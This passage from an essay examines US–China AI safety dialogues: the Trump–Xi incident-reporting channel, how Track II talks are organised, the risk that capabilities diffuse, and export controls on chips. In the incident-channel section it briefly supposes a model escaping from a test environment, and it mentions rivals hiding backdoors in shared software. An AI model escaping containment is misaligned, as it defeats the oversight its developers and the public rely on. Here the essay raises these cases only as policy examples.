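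Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, uses "AI" throughout. The two statements also differ on the timing of the next exchange, which is "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

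The two governments also differ on how the dialogue fits into global AI governance. Asked whether it would be a sufficient framework for governing AI globally, China's foreign ministry said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI while Xi called for coordination on safety.

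Before Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he highlighted a different result, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place as a separate session. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

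In 2023, Guest, Aird and Heide included safety testing and incident monitoring among their suggested topics for dialogues. The overlap is weak evidence of influence, because they took these ideas from prominent proposals already in circulation. The agreement on military decisions falls in an area they advised organisers not to dwell on. Xiao would have reason to claim some credit for unofficial talks, but says only that IDAIS and a growing number of Track II dialogues already discuss many of the technical issues.

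She thinks the main obstacles are political. This is a problem for the stepping-stone argument, because the scientists have already agreed on the technical questions, and further agreement among them cannot remove a political obstacle. She adds that Beijing has not publicly set out what it wants from the official dialogue. Hass says the two sides must align their agendas before they meet, or they will repeat the mistake of 2024.

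Sheehan doubts that the two countries can now make binding agreements with real force. He wants each to make its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does, and to use talks to learn from the other country and find out how well that country understands the risks. He sees a place for Track II dialogues on less sensitive subjects. On this view, unofficial talks may not lead to a treaty for some time, but they could still improve what each country does at home.

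They could also help with the incident channel, which the leaders announced without explaining how it would work. In September, Berkowitz noted that nobody had said what kinds of incident would justify using it. In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Someone will have to decide, for example, whether a model escaping from a test environment without harming anyone should trigger a warning to the other government. Scientists from both countries could propose an answer without committing either government to it.

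## How dialogue copes with rivalry and export controls

Scientists from the United States and China can settle questions like these together only if the rivalry between their governments doesn't take over the discussion. Guest and colleagues try to prevent this mainly through choices organisers make beforehand, such as who pays, where the group meets, who attends and what is on the agenda. These choices can keep many disputes out of the meeting, but they help less with export controls, the limits governments put on selling or sharing technology abroad, because that dispute is about who gets to build powerful AI.

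### Money, places and people

Organisers should look for funders with no strong ties to a political party and no reputation for being especially hawkish or dovish towards a participating country. Pugwash took a lot of money from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton, whom Americans saw as biased towards communism, and it seems to have lost credibility in the United States as a result. Better funding would not have solved the whole problem, since other groups avoided Pugwash because they thought it too anti-communist. SAIF refuses money from corporate AI labs, which protects the dialogues from the suspicion that they serve a company, but a foundation with strong views on China could still cause the kind of trouble that Eaton did.

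Guest and colleagues also recommend meeting on neutral ground, where neither side seems to be in control. They suggest Singapore and Switzerland, which are on fairly good terms with both powers. IDAIS has instead alternated its five meetings between US allies (Britain and Italy) and China. This gives both sides the advantage of hosting, but some participants always need a visa from the other side, and visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash.

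Participants from third countries make a meeting look less like a contest between two powers, and outsiders may see the result as more legitimate. But most of the leading experts outside the United States and China work in countries allied with the United States. Of the ten countries that had produced the most AI research, only India was neither one of the two rivals nor a clear US ally. An organiser who simply invites the best people in the world may end up with a group that seems skewed against China. Inviting people from neutral or China-allied countries corrects the balance, but they may have less relevant knowledge or less influence. A wider range of countries also makes agreement harder, though the paper still expects it to be better in most cases. Inviting hawks as well as doves serves a similar purpose, since people at home can easily ignore a group whose members all share an attitude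 they reject.

Participants will still bring some of the rivalry with them, as misunderstandings. Jones describes a dialogue in which each group believed its own side's politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each was waiting for the other to act first. He broke the deadlock by pointing out that they held the same belief about each other. An American who assumes that Beijing can simply order its AI companies to slow down may be making the same mistake.

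Language causes misunderstandings too. Guest and colleagues suggest that experts from both countries write a shared glossary, since one seems to have helped the two countries cooperate on nuclear security. It would need an entry for "safety". *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, says that the Chinese word *anquan* has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to loss of control over AI. Two people could therefore agree that AI must be safe while one is thinking of a runaway system and the other of politically sensitive text.

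### Leaving disputes off the agenda

The advice to avoid military uses of AI, such as detecting submarines, comes from a worry that people will treat one side's gain as the other's loss once national security is the subject. One version of this is the security dilemma, in which a state takes steps to protect itself, its rival sees them as a threat and responds, and both end up less secure.

Setting aside the wider US–China disputes involves a harder trade-off. Arguing about them may keep participants from ever getting to AI safety, but participants who never mention them may design a measure that the disputes make unworkable.

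One topic suggested in the 2023 report, tracking large clusters of AI chips, shows why safety talks are hard to separate from export controls. Tracking would let a regulator notice a company that owns many chips but has not applied for a licence to train a powerful model. Since AI companies often rent their chips, cloud providers might also have to tell the regulator who their customers are. The report presents this as a way to enforce safety rules, but an American official could use much the same records to find Chinese companies renting American chips. Chinese scientists would therefore have good reason to ask what the tracking was for. If a facilitator ruled that question off topic, the meeting would stay friendly, but the participants would not address the main obstacle.

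### How a safety meeting could speed up AI

Anyone who argues that AI could cause a catastrophe also has to argue that it could be very powerful, and listeners may remember the power better than the danger. Guest, Aird and Heide write that they and people they know had repeatedly seen others respond to information about large-scale risks partly by wanting their own group to develop or deploy AI faster. They acknowledge that this evidence is only anecdotal, but it is a real problem for their argument in favour of publishing a readout. An American official who reads that Chinese scientists fear advanced AI may be reassured that China will be careful. He also learns that they expect it to be extremely powerful, which he may take as a reason to hurry. The authors advise keeping the discussion on safety, but that does not change how officials interpret the result.

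The report's other concern of this kind is "capabilities diffusion", the spread of know-how for building more powerful AI. Researchers may share such know-how because they want to talk about their work, or because they can't explain a safety problem without describing how a model was built. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a follow-up that Heide did not work on, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give answers more like the ones they prefer. This makes the model easier to control but also more useful, including to someone who wants to use it for an attack.

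Diffusion could do harm in three ways:

- Companies and universities that fear it may not let their people attend.
- It could speed up progress at the frontier, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems.
- It could enable more actors to build very advanced AI, which would make coordination harder and raise the chance that one of them is reckless or malicious.

The authors qualify the last two points by saying that the relationship between the speed of progress and safety is complicated, and that some people want wider access to AI because they legitimately fear a concentration of power.

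They suggest three main safeguards: organisers can ban sharing technical details that would help someone build more capable systems, select people who are likely to follow the rules, and focus on conceptual questions. For example, participants could discuss what evidence a developer should need before releasing a model without describing how anyone trains one. Organisers could also leave out researchers who work directly on frontier capabilities, unless a dialogue particularly needs them. IDAIS has not gone that far. Its signatories include senior people from Chinese AI companies, who could reveal the most sensitive information but are also best able to change what their companies do.

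Guest and colleagues think people should not overstate the risk. A researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it or present it at a conference. One who wants to keep it secret will presumably do so at a dialogue too, especially in front of people from a rival country. This argument is convincing about deliberate sharing but less so about slips, which seem more likely over shared meals and excursions. Guest and colleagues also concede that a researcher might be happy to discuss work he has not got round to publishing.

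Guest and Williams also warn that participants might reveal how capable their country's AI is, against their government's wishes. If a rival learned that a country's AI-based cyber defences were excellent, it could invest in other forms of attack. It is less clear whether such disclosures would make countries race harder. Guest and Williams cite one formal model in which more information makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the odds of getting the technology first. They recommend topics that avoid revealing either know-how or capabilities, such as red lines, lessons from national regulation, and safety methods that add little to a model's abilities, like detecting hazardous behaviour by AI systems.

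### Where rivals could work together

SAIF's staff addressed the problem in two papers published in 2025. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both, and Conor McGurk co-authored the first. Heide is not listed as an author of either, so the papers show how his colleagues developed the subject rather than what he thinks of it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses four areas of research by the harm that cooperation could do. Working with a rival might advance the most powerful AI systems in general, help the rival in particular, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be less challenging areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations.

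Verification means checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Confirming a claim seldom makes the model more capable, and the parties can agree in advance what a check may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let others fly over their territory only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still learn about weaknesses in its hardware, and a country that helped design the checks could build in a way to cheat. Proposed safeguards include developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws.

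Protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, which would be useful for the new US–China incident channel. They mostly record what both sides already know, so they reveal little. But governments and companies could use the process of writing them to promote their own interests, as they sometimes do in international standards bodies.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety research could also train a dangerous model. Evaluations can be risky because testers try to get a model's best performance, and their methods may also be useful for improving it. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tests, and developers have since built the instruction into some of their systems. A test of whether AI could attack a country's power grid might also require details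 of the grid, while a test for biased answers would not.

Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of cooperation and leave the benefits to later work, so their ranking is a poor guide to what a dialogue should discuss first. An evaluation that shows a model can help design a biological weapon might be worth a fair amount of leakage, and the safest topics may be the least useful. Bucknall and colleagues also say that rivals should not necessarily avoid the two harder areas.

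The other paper looks for common ground. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, read 44 policy and company documents, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American, and graded how far the two countries' positions overlapped. The overlap was strong on the need for reliable systems and for telling users how systems work. It was also strong on using AI to improve safety and on consulting a range of interested parties. On dangerous capabilities, testing and external audits it was moderate. The authors then proposed different topics for different forums:

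| Forum | Proposed topic |
|---|---|
| Government talks | Testing models for capabilities relevant to national security, and keeping those capabilities from non-state actors |
| Technical standards bodies | Reliability and robustness of commercial products |
| Industry groups | Labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin |
| Track II dialogues on governance | Model registration, and thresholds based on computing power |
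| Track II dialogues among scientists, such as IDAIS | Using AI systems to improve AI safety |

The American side of this comparison is narrow. Of the 189 American passages that Siddiqui and colleagues analysed, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since repealed. The researchers acknowledge this and also point out that the subjects on which two countries agree are not necessarily the ones they most need to discuss.

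Their topic for IDAIS may also be hard for scientists from both countries to discuss in detail, even if they find it easy to agree on. One way for AI to improve safety is to help evaluate new models, but Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation one of the more challenging areas for rivals. An AI system that can do safety research could probably also do other AI research, which Heide and his co-authors warned about in their paper on automated research.

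The overlap was weak on "input controls", which the paper defines as limits on the sale, distribution or use of data or computing power. These include the American controls on chips.

### Export controls on both sides

Heide does not appear to have taken a public position on export controls. Guest and Williams cite an article he wrote alone, *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence Is Growing*, but as evidence of high-level concern in China about AI risk, not for anything about chips. *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin* introduces a fortnightly newsletter from Safe AI Forum (SAIF) that covers export controls and economic policy as one of its five main areas. The newsletter's authors write for themselves, so an opinion there is not SAIF's position, let alone Heide's.

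In January 2026, Washington reopened a route for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under licence, while Congress was becoming more interested in restricting remote access to advanced chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's policy memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called these mixed signals. Remote access is important because it lets a company rent chips in another country without importing them. In July, Graylin found that Chinese developers still trained their best models largely on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which they reached through offshore partners.

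A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

China has been preparing its own export controls. By July its commerce ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restrictions on advanced models, chip technology and training data, according to the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026). In October the ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempt technology already public through open-source releases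 or papers. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the draft was "not the end of open weight" models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse. When news of possible restrictions appeared in the summer, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* thought it unclear whether they came from concern about alignment or fear of losing know-how. The motive may make little difference to a scientist at a dialogue. American academics who work with foreign colleagues may already have to check whether their subject is on a government control list. If China's final list covers technical know-how, Chinese participants will have to be similarly careful. The rule against sharing technical specifics will then protect them from their own authorities as well as guard against diffusion.

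Chinese contacts told Graylin that American export controls make AI less safe. They argued that labs short of computing power have less for testing and are more likely to cut corners, so an American government that really cared about safety would make more chips available. The argument has some merit, because testing a large model takes computing power that a lab could otherwise use for training. But the people making it would benefit from getting the chips. Graylin also found that China's leading labs generally treat safety as a matter of complying with regulations, so a lab with more chips might simply use them to train a bigger model.

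Supporters of the controls reply that they are meant to slow China down. Practitioners described Huawei's AI chips as roughly two generations behind the leading ones, and projections made in Congress suggest that China will not produce an equivalent of the H200 until 2028. Some supporters also consider the controls a safety measure. The blog post *Export Controls Are AI Safety* defends this view against Zilan Qian, who had argued that Americans hinder safety work with Chinese counterparts by treating export controls and AI safety as the same thing.

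The reasoning behind capabilities diffusion gives the post some support, because if it is dangerous for more actors to learn how to build very advanced AI, it is presumably also dangerous for more actors to get the chips. Anyone who takes that danger seriously needs a reason to guard the know-how but sell the chips. Qian's point can still be right, because a measure may reduce one risk while making it harder to cooperate on others. Graylin thinks the controls do hurt Chinese labs, but that further tightening would achieve less and do more damage to trust. His Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate on safety but doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. They most often asked for Washington to take Chinese companies off its sanctions and export-control lists.

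A country can withhold technology from a rival and still help it avoid accidents. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues explain that it could do so because both sides gained from preventing accidents and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Scientists at a dialogue could look for AI safety methods that can likewise be shared without making a rival's models more capable. Human feedback training would not qualify, because it makes a model more useful as well as safer.
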